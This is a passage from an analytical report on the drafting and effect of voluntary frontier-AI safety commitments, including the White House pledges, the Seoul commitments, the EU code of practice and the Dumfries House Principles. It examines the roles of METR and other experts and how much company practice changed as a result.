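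Google signed in the end, but the concessions did not win over Meta, which refused to sign a final text that was weaker in several respects than the draft it had rejected in February. Nemitz and Oueslati had noted that Meta announced its decision months before the text was finished, which they took as a sign that its refusal had little to do with the code's contents.

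## Safety nonprofits and lab-adjacent experts as co-authors

Companies and governments had help writing these texts. Some of the central ideas, above all the threshold, came partly from lab-adjacent experts, meaning specialists outside the companies who have worked for or written with them, or who share their funders or staff. These ties are fairly easy to document because many of the experts disclosed them, but their effect is much harder to show.

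### METR's several jobs

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who led the team, had worked at OpenAI. METR says it introduced the idea of safety frameworks, which it calls frontier safety policies, in 2023.

Anthropic published the first full responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, but the design came at least partly from a nonprofit, ARC Evals. Anthropic acknowledged that it had modelled the policy on ARC Evals' framework, although ARC Evals published its own explanation of the idea a week later. The idea then probably reached the Seoul commitments through the UK guide.

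ARC Evals wanted a responsible scaling policy to cover five things: the limits beyond which a model would be too dangerous, the protections needed before a model reached those limits, the tests that would give early warning, the response if a model passed a limit, and accountability. The first four are in the Seoul commitments in some form. Accountability was weakened the most. ARC Evals wanted outsiders to be able to check that a company was keeping its promises, whereas a Seoul signatory only has to explain what part outsiders play, if any.

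METR has since advised companies such as G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that signed in Seoul, on their frameworks. It keeps an index of published frameworks and compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in August 2024. By March 2025 the comparison covered twelve companies. METR has also published template frameworks that companies can adapt, and it reviews the reports in which companies assess the risks of their own models.

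A template gives METR the most direct influence on wording, but the comparison of company frameworks may matter more. A list of what most frameworks share helps officials who need to know what is normal. It can also turn the average into the standard, because it omits strict measures that only one company has adopted.

METR also has a possible conflict of interest, because it reviews companies' conduct under a type of policy it helped invent and would presumably like to see succeed. Money is less of a concern, because METR relies on donations and says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. The access still matters because a company that dislikes a review can decline to cooperate with the next one, unless a law or contract obliges it to.

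### "Frontier AI Regulation"

In July 2023, about two weeks before the White House pledges, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung worked at GovAI, the research organization that later contributed to the UK guide, and Barnhart at Google DeepMind. The other 22 authors included OpenAI and Microsoft staff, academics, lawyers and think-tank researchers. Listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

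The paper argues that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and capabilities can spread quickly through theft or open release. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments needed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that let regulators see what companies were doing, and a way to make companies comply. To secure compliance, they discussed giving a regulator enforcement powers and requiring a license to develop or deploy a frontier model.

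They also proposed four initial standards. Developers would assess a model's risks before deploying it, let outside experts examine it, base the decision to deploy on the results, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards. All four resemble provisions in the later texts. The resemblance is weak evidence that the paper influenced the White House pledges, because officials had been meeting the companies since April and the text must have been nearly finished when the paper came out. Several of its authors also worked for companies that were about to sign, so the same ideas could have reached the White House by other routes.

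But none of the four international texts requires a license. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, answered the paper that July with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that such controls would concentrate power in the companies allowed to build the models, and could make society less safe. This was an early form of the entry-barrier charge, and it had some basis, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the US Senate in May for a licensing agency. But if the paper was part of an attempt to keep out competitors through international codes, the attempt failed to secure licensing, its most important point.

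### The nine people behind the EU safety chapter

The Commission listed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, nine of whom led the three working groups on systemic risk. The work of those groups became the code's chapter on safety and security.

| Expert | Role in the drafting | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | Medical University of Vienna |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | AI governance research at Oxford |
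| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Formerly at DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical mitigation | Université de Montréal; chair of the International AI Safety Report |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | KIRA Center, a Berlin nonprofit; a lead writer of the same report |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Cambridge; formerly an adviser to the UK's technology secretary |
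| Marietje Schaake | Chair, internal governance | Stanford; formerly a member of the European Parliament |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, internal governance | GovAI; formerly at the UK Cabinet Office |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, internal governance | AI governance research at Stanford |

Most of the nine people who led the working groups came from universities, and Google's description of them as "members of civil society" fits a few at most. They were not company people either, though Zacherl had worked for a frontier developer and Anderljung had written with employees of several. Schaake was a prominent critic of the industry and published *The Tech Coup*, a book about its power, in the month the Commission appointed her.

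The links to the British government are closer than those to the companies. Zacherl, Rajkumar and Anderljung had all worked for it, and Bengio and Privitera worked on a scientific report it commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit. These links would help explain why the EU code's provisions on risk levels and safety frameworks resemble those in the Seoul commitments. However, the chairs had a simpler reason to use the Seoul model, since most of the companies they were writing for had already promised to follow it.

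### Money, marriages and job changes

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk that became Coefficient Giving in 2025, lists several grants to GovAI in its public database. In 2017 it also announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI and said that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board.

The same announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Daniela is president, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center. The people behind the first safety framework and those behind the nonprofit that inspired it had therefore known each other for years.

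Karnofsky later moved from funding to policy writing. In September 2024, as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, he defended the approach behind safety frameworks in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Carnegie disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

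Readers had good reason to discount the Carnegie paper somewhat, and the disclosure let them do so. The paper appeared four months after the Seoul summit, so it cannot have shaped the summit's text. It could have influenced the EU drafters, who were just starting work, but nothing in the chairs' notes suggests that it did.

Others moved into government. Jade Leung, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* while at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Christiano became head of AI safety at its American counterpart in April 2024. Governments had few other places to recruit people who could test a frontier model. As a result, officials, outside evaluators and company staff had often been colleagues, and might share assumptions that none of them thought to question.

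### A single network, or a check on the companies?

On one reading, a small network carried its own priorities into every text. Its members worried most about catastrophes, such as biological attacks and loss of control over AI. The Seoul commitments left out the White House pledges' references to bias, discrimination and privacy, and the final EU code did not make discrimination a mandatory risk.

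The Hiroshima code does not fit the network reading well, because it contains no thresholds and the G7 governments added human rights, personal data and copyright. The history of the EU code also counts against this reading. The same nine experts first made discrimination a mandatory risk and dropped it only after Google and Microsoft lobbied for the change. If the experts' own priorities had been the cause, discrimination would more likely have been missing from the start. The reading is strongest for Seoul, where the UK guide supplied most of the structure and several of the guide's contributors belonged to the network.

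On the other reading, these experts obtained measures that companies resisted. The best example is external evaluation, which was one of the four standards in *Frontier AI Regulation* and survived in the EU code, with exceptions, although Google opposed making it mandatory. Anderljung worked on both texts, but many other participants also demanded external evaluation, so he cannot take all the credit.

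Some of the experts now criticize the companies in public. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm rather than because of the company's safeguards.

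This was damaging to Anthropic, the first company to adopt METR's idea, and publishing it counts against the suspicion that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. It does not show that METR had much power over the texts of 2023 and 2024. The Seoul commitments weakened METR's early demand for outside verification more than any other part of its proposal, which suggests that governments and companies accepted the rest of the design more readily than outside checks.

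### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, published the newest text, a set of ten principles for AI. The principles are named after the Scottish estate where King Charles III had gathered AI leaders in September.

Before that meeting, a royal official said that the King would not offer his own views and wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate", according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he nevertheless urged the guests to keep the technology under human control. They included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*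 (Faisal, 2026) also lists staff from Anthropic, OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar and UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan.

The organizers differed in how they described the September guests. The King's Foundation, which is based at the estate, described them as representatives from "civil society, the technology sector and government" in its statement, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only "leading voices from the artificial intelligence sector".

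It is not clear who drafted the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, names Ditchley as the drafter. Ditchley itself said only that the principles "evolved through further confidential discussions" that it had facilitated, and named Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. It wrote that the reception at Buckingham Palace also brought together "leading voices" from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy, but did not list them, so the announcement does not show whether a rights group or an evaluator such as METR attended.

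The talks lasted less than three months. LaCasse reports that the King said afterwards that there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell what the disagreements were about or who gave way. The process was much less open than the drafting of the EU code, though the stakes were also lower because the text has no legal force.

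Reports conflict on whether any company signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. But Faisal writes that the five-page document has no list of signatories, and KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relays a report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support". Ditchley's announcement does not mention signatures. It is safest to say that leading developers helped write the principles and publicly backed them.

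The summaries by Constantin and Faisal together give the substance of all ten:

- Human progress depends on AI.
- AI has to work for the good of both humanity and nature.
- Developers of the most advanced systems should be cautious, as a matter of common sense.
- Nobody should gain unchecked power through AI, whether a person, a company or a country.
- Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. Decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must remain with a human.
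- The principles apply to the physical world too, including robots and self-driving cars.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- People should share the benefits and burdens fairly, including the use of energy, water and land.
- AI should create fulfilling work and protect the entry-level jobs in which young people start.
- AI should widen access to education, especially for disadvantaged young people.

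The document covers a much wider range of subjects than the Seoul commitments, including work, education and the concentration of power, which specialists in catastrophic risk mostly left to others. It also refers to "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

The principles are much less clear about what developers must do. The call for caution sets no threshold, and almost any company could describe its products as safe by design. The most specific item, on life-and-death decisions, would rule out fully autonomous weapons for any government or company that took it literally. But it mainly concerns the people who use AI, and requires little of a developer unless it sells to armies, courts or hospitals.

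Ditchley wrote that its aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Hassabis praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). A company has an obvious interest in a text that doesn't prescribe regulation. But ABC News reports that Hassabis also said safety research needed more time and ten times the resources and talent, which is more concrete than anything in the summaries of the principles.

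John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, told Ditchley that it was up to engineers to turn the principles into practice. He wanted clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, continued testing as systems change, and the ability to intervene when something goes wrong. The White House pledges, the UK guide and the EU code were earlier attempts to specify similar things.

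The same developers were accepting firmer obligations elsewhere that week. LaCasse reports that a White House task force and the major American labs had agreed on deadlines for four commitments from a separate September 2026 text. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The penalty for missing a deadline is unknown.

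The Dumfries text may be used again. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in January 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester, according to ABC News. British officials would then need wording that the leading developers can accept, and the ten principles are an obvious source.

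## Which companies wrote the texts and which followed them

The 13 experts behind the EU code are the only people any government has named as drafters of these texts. Officials consulted some companies, and many companies signed, but nobody has published a record of a company writing any of the texts. The table therefore has no column for drafting. It covers the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including all seven original White House signatories.

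| Company | White House pledges (signature) | OECD task force (consultation) | Seoul commitments (signature) | EU provider workshops (consultation) | EU code, September 2026 (signature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | Yes | Refused |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
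| Cohere, IBM | September 2023 | No | May 2024 | Not named | Yes |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | February 2025 | Not named | No |
| Inflection AI | July 2023 | No | May 2024 | Not named | No |
| xAI | No | No | May 2024 | Not named | Safety chapter only |
| G42, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No | No | May 2024 | Not named | No |
| Magic, MiniMax, 01.ai | No | No | February 2025 | Not named | No |

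Most entries come from official lists. The White House named eight more companies that made its pledges in September 2023, and three of them later signed in Seoul. MLex (2025) reported the four late additions to the Seoul list. The workshop column is less reliable. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) names no companies, so the column relies on names reported by Corporate Europe Observatory and in MLex's *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice*. Only some of the roughly 30 names on the full workshop list are public, so a company marked "not named" may well have attended.

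Five US companies appear at every stage, and Meta at every stage but the last. This does not prove regulatory capture, because governments would have produced much the same pattern by inviting the developers of the strongest models. But these companies had already discussed testing, security and reporting with several governments by the time the EU experts began drafting, which gave them an advantage over newcomers.

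Some of the same companies signed the newest voluntary texts. In September 2026 the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed another non-binding White House pledge, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

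Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice*, reported that the Commission had invited a few large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to a meeting on 2 July 2025, where it would show them the final version of the EU code eight days before publication. This makes the complaint by Nemitz and Oueslati about exclusive access more credible, though it does not show that the companies could still change the code.

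### The companies that joined in Seoul

G42, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Zhipu appear only as signatories in Seoul. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one four days before the summit. Those three had already done most of what the text required, while the five newcomers had less than nine months to write a framework.

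There is no record of any of the five companies helping to write the text. In the UK government's announcement, G42's technology chief said the company was proud to "join this coalition", and Zhipu's chief executive spoke generally about aligning AI with human values. The announcement has no statement from Naver or Samsung. This is consistent with the companies having accepted a finished text, but executives rarely describe drafting in a press release, so some of the companies may have sent comments.

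They may also have been able to influence the text indirectly, through their governments. South Korea co-hosted the summit, and the White House had consulted South Korea and the United Arab Emirates about the pledges that later became the Seoul text's list of best practices. TII is part of the Abu Dhabi government's research system. The White House did not consult China, so Zhipu did not have even this indirect opportunity.

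The newcomers followed rules that others had written, but they did so by choice. Signing demanded little, since each company could set its own thresholds, and it brought recognition. The UK government described the 16 signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which was valuable publicity for a developer little known outside its own region.

### Meta, xAI and the changing EU list

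Meta refused to sign the EU code, although it had about as much access to the drafters as any company. According to TechInformed, Meta called the code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path".

Industry lobbyists disagreed about whether signing was worthwhile. Stieffatre reports in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called the code a "disproportionate burden" that left signatories worse off than companies that did not sign. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the code's better protection of trade secrets and closer fit with the Act.

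Amazon and Google signed within three weeks, so they presumably did not share CCIA's view of the costs or thought the benefits were greater. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The incentives did put pressure on companies, but they could refuse, as Meta did.

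xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) makes clear, but some lists of signatories include the company without mentioning this. TechInformed reports that xAI criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". Its choice is further evidence that copyright was a harder subject than safety for some developers.

The number of signatories has fallen since the code appeared. Euronews counted 26 on 1 August 2025, and the European Commission's list later grew to 28, plus xAI, but by September 2026 it had shrunk to 21, plus xAI. Eight little-known companies had left the list, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and AI Studio Delta had joined it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a signatory may withdraw at any time, but the list gives no reasons for the departures. Some of these companies may have decided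 they did not count as model providers. All the large developers that signed in 2025 were still on the list.

### Chinese developers

Three Chinese developers have signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.ai signed the following February. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories of the EU code, and none of these seven had joined by September 2026. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and no Chinese company was on the OECD's task force.

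Some of the absent developers signed a Chinese text instead. In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close links to the government, published its own *AI Safety Commitments*, which seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The commitments include red-teaming, data security and transparency about what models can do, which overlap with the best practices in the Seoul text. These topics were standard by then, so the overlap is weak evidence that the alliance borrowed from Seoul.

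Alibaba and DeepSeek compete directly with American companies and publish open-weight models, but neither has signed the Seoul commitments. Their absence weakens the theory that American companies used voluntary codes to burden their rivals. Under the AI Act, however, a Chinese developer that wants European customers has to meet duties that American competitors helped interpret through their comments on the Act's code of practice.

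### How later adopters changed the model

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements, such as thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Six frameworks contain all nine: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The following table compares G42's framework with those of three other later adopters.

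| Company | Elements present | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting | Main harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 9 of 9 | Yes | Development and deployment | Biological threats, cyberattacks |
| Naver | 5 of 9 | No | Deployment | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons |
| Nvidia | 5 of 9 | No | Development | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination |
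| Cohere | 4 of 9 | No | None | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |

G42, which METR advised, stayed close to the original design. Cohere kept much of the structure, including security for model weights, deployment safeguards and accountability arrangements, but replaced the catastrophic risks with harms that its products might plausibly cause. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and a bank that uses its model to sort applications has more reason to worry about a discrimination claim than about a biological weapon.

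Cohere had signaled this reading at the summit. In the UK government's announcement, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight as the most pressing concerns, although the text he endorsed dealt with severe risks.

Nvidia makes the chips that most developers use to train their models, and it also releases its own models. It kept catastrophic risks, but made a model's risk category depend on its capabilities, its intended use and how autonomously it acts. This suits a company whose models end up in many products, since the same model might need few safeguards in a tool that summarizes documents and many more in one that operates machinery.

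These changes are sensible for a developer whose models are well behind the frontier, since testing whether they can help with biological weapons may reveal little. They are also convenient, because a company without capability thresholds has no fixed point at which it must strengthen its safeguards. Such thresholds were central to the Seoul text. However, METR drew its list of elements from the earliest frameworks, so it measures later adopters against the leaders' design. Nvidia and Cohere both cover discrimination, which the Seoul text left out.

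### Small providers, open models and businesses downstream

Most small providers can ignore the EU code's safety chapter because their models do not carry systemic risk. For small and medium-sized companies whose models do, the chapter says that simpler ways to comply should be possible.

The Act itself partly exempts developers of open models. They owe the AI Office less documentation if the license is genuinely free and the weights, architecture and usage information are public, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

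Meta has published the weights of a small model with 30 billion parameters, which may qualify for the law's exemption for open models if its license does. When Meta released its flagship, Muse Wonder, in October 2026, it did not say whether it would publish the weights. If Muse Wonder carries systemic risk, publishing its weights would not make it exempt. The exemption therefore benefits small open models but not those at the frontier, where the worry about irreversible release is greatest.

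Businesses that build products on someone else's model generally have no duties under the code. They should benefit from it, because the Act requires model providers to give them technical documentation. But they can lose when model providers win concessions. Corporate Europe Observatory describes a letter in which civil society groups objected to making product builders solely responsible for assessing some risks, which it calls a long-standing aim of the largest technology companies.

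In the case of discrimination, weaker rules for the largest companies also left more of the work to smaller ones. The Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so a start-up that sells such software based on a large developer's model has to deal with bias in its product. But the start-up cannot inspect the data that may have caused the bias. When the chairs took discrimination off the mandatory list, the developer had less to check and the start-up could expect less help.

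The claim that the EU code was designed to burden rivals is less convincing when applied to developers. The companies with the most access to the drafters also have the most duties and attract the regulator's attention first. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover, so larger companies face higher maximum fines.

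The claim best fits mid-sized developers approaching the frontier. Tests, security and outside evaluators cost roughly the same whether a company has 200 employees or 20,000, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had the staff for this work. Under the Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies, including open-weight developers, will exceed that threshold unless the Commission raises it.

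## What the commitments asked beyond existing practice

The texts mostly described what the leading companies were already doing, though more of the content was new for the companies behind them. The same pledge could be a real change for Cohere and make no difference to Anthropic, so what the commitments added has to be assessed separately for each company.

### How to measure additionality

Comparing each duty in the text with what each company was doing the day before it signed shows which duties were new to every signatory and which were new only to companies that lagged behind. It is harder to find out what each company did afterwards and whether it would have done the same without the text.

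A commitment can ask for something new and still change nothing, because companies may ignore it. A year after the White House pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described adherence as "patchy". A company can hardly break a pledge that only describes what it already does, so some of the pledges probably went beyond existing practice, but they changed less than they were meant to.

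Even when a company clearly did something new, it is difficult to establish whether a commitment caused it. In the second White House pledge, the companies promised to "establish or join a forum" on safety standards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, as Ee and O'Brien recount in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Five days is too short to set up an industry body, so the four companies must have planned it before they signed, and they might have launched it without the pledge.

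The negotiations could also have prompted the plan. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023) reports that the White House and the companies had been working on the pledges since May. A company that expected to promise something might have started doing it in June, and a comparison with its practices the day before signing would miss that effect.

The evidence is also limited because outsiders can see only what companies publish. A company that tests its models carefully but says nothing about it will seem to lag behind others. When it publishes a policy, it will seem to have changed its behavior, even though the policy only describes what it was already doing.

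### The White House pledges and their scope clause

Five of the eight pledges the seven companies made applied to no model then on the market, because the scope clause in the White House text limits pledges about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

The clause restricts the pledges on red-teaming, model weights, rewards for finding flaws, marking AI-generated content and public reporting. It does not restrict the three on sharing information, researching societal risks and applying AI to society's problems, which are the hardest to check. The pledge on marking content is further limited to systems that a company introduces after it has developed watermarking or a similar method, and the text sets no deadline for developing one.

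There is a reasonable case for the scope clause, since companies cannot run pre-release tests on models they have already released, and the most worrying capabilities were those that nobody had seen yet. But the clause also meant that these five pledges did not apply to a new model that only caught up with GPT-4, so they did little to get companies that were behind to adopt the leaders' precautions.

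Several observers thought at the time that the companies were promising what they already did. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described red-teaming as a practice "in which many AI companies already engage". The newsletter The Batch, in *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, judged all the pledges except watermarking relatively easy to fulfill. It pointed out that many established companies already paid independent parties to test for safety and security.

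White House officials conceded to Diamond that some of the companies had already put some of the pledges into practice, but argued that the pledges as a whole would raise standards and serve as a "bridge to regulation". Their best example was outside testing. Most of the seven companies already tested their models internally, but they had never all promised to let outside experts test the models before release. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed the process, hoped that a government regulator might later take over the outside testing.

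The officials were right that a promise of outside testing from all seven companies was new, even if some of them already did it. However, as Ee and O'Brien noted, the text does not explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could let experts test a model, learn that it was dangerous, and release it without breaking the pledge.

The claim that the pledges would raise standards was also hard to check. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no metrics or benchmarks for judging whether companies had kept their pledges, and the White House could not give a timeline for self-reporting or outside checks. Watermarking and outside testing are the most likely additions to existing practice, but nobody recorded what each company was already doing in enough detail to measure the change.

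### How many companies wrote a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to measure because the companies promised to publish a document by a certain date. In its press release (copy kept by Longterm Wiki), the UK government said that companies would publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", so officials knew that some companies already had.

Three of the 16 original signatories already had a framework when they signed: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through Google DeepMind). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes those three frameworks as an inspiration for the commitments. The other 13 companies had until the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 to produce one.

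In the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had signed the commitments only that February, so ten of the original 16 signatories had a framework. That means seven of the 13 that needed to write a new one had done so: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI.

| Signatories | Framework in METR's count | Another kind of document | Neither |
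|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | 10 | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Four that joined in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | None | MiniMax, 01.ai |

The last two columns come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents. IBM summarized its existing governance practices but did not write a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A more generous count would include both companies.

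MiniMax and 01.ai at first had a reason for not having published a framework, since MLex reported their signatures only three days before the summit. But in December 2025 METR still counted only twelve companies with published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. The commitments apparently had little further effect on companies that had missed the deadline.

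Some of these companies may have thought they had nothing to write about, because the text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several signatories were well behind. But the text does not explicitly exempt those signatories, and Cohere and Naver both published frameworks. METR has also written a template for companies that have not reached the frontier.

The number of published frameworks also overstates how fully the signatories kept their pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. The ten included Meta and xAI, both of which METR counted as having frameworks. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The grades depend on the group's own judgment, but the gap between its count and METR's shows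 how many companies had frameworks that did not cover everything they had promised.

The Seoul commitments probably caused most of the seven new frameworks. Cohere's framework and xAI's draft are both dated February 2025, the month of the deadline, and all twelve companies in METR's count had signed. Companies that already planned to write a framework may have been more willing to sign, which would explain part of the pattern. The EU code is another possible cause. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), the code's second draft, from December 2024, already required signatories to adopt a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. But the EU's rules did not apply until August, so they do not explain why companies published in February.

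### What was new in the eight Seoul paragraphs

On the day of the announcement, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compared each paragraph of the commitments with what the companies were already doing (*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, 2024). He described the comparison as off the top of his head and asked for corrections. It relies on public information, so it may miss work that companies kept private, but it is still the closest thing to a baseline from the day of signing.

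| Seoul paragraph | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Anthropic and Google did it well; OpenAI probably did, but had published no details | Some tests at Meta |
| II. Set thresholds | All three had them in general terms | None |
| III. Explain safeguards | All three promised safeguards, with few details | None |
| IV. Plan for a breach | Anthropic and OpenAI would pause if necessary; Google would make a plan | None |
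| V. Keep improving | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| VI. Assign responsibility | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| VII. Inform the public and trusted actors | Anthropic promised to publish results "where possible"; OpenAI had not published a promised scorecard | Nothing noted |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | No explicit explanation, though all three had taken some steps | Nothing noted |

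Paragraphs II to IV were thus new to 13 companies and largely familiar to three. The near-empty column for paragraph I is more surprising, because Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft had already made the White House pledge on red-teaming. The scope clause may explain this, since the pledge applied only to models stronger than those on the market in July 2023, and these six companies may not have released one yet.

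The commitments went beyond the leading companies' existing practice in a few places. Stein-Perlman read Google DeepMind's framework as committing the company only to make a plan after it detected warning signs. Four days after the framework was published, Google signed the firmer Seoul promise to stop in the extreme case. However, METR's first comparison, in August 2024, identified conditions for halting in the framework, so the size of the change is debatable.

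None of the three leaders was sharing models properly with outside evaluators before release. Google had given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to its Gemini model, but only to a version trained to be harmless, with its safety filters on. Evaluators need a less restricted version to test what a model can do. The Seoul text could have set a new requirement for every company on outside evaluation, but it left the use of outside evaluators up to each one.

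The nine companies that followed the original three adopted their practice unevenly. According to METR's December 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the nine had set capability thresholds. Only G42, Meta and Microsoft had conditions for halting both development and deployment, although all nine had promised in Seoul to halt both if necessary. METR checked only whether each framework contained these elements, not how demanding they were.

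### The EU code compared with company practice

The baseline for the EU code has to include the AI Act as well as company practice. The Act binds model providers whether or not they sign the code, so a company may adopt a new measure because of the Act rather than the code. The code adds something only where it is more specific than the Act, or where signing leads a company to do more than it would have done to comply with the Act by other means.

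METR's December 2025 comparison makes it possible to set some of the code's safety measures beside the twelve published frameworks.

| Duty in the final EU code | Precedent among the twelve companies | What the code added |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | All twelve | The AI Office receives it |
| Secure model weights | Eleven | A minimum set of attackers to guard against |
| Define risk tiers by capability | Nine | Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level |
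| Have outsiders evaluate models before release | Mostly intentions | A requirement, with exceptions |
| Report serious incidents | Not among METR's nine common elements | Deadlines, adapted from the Act |
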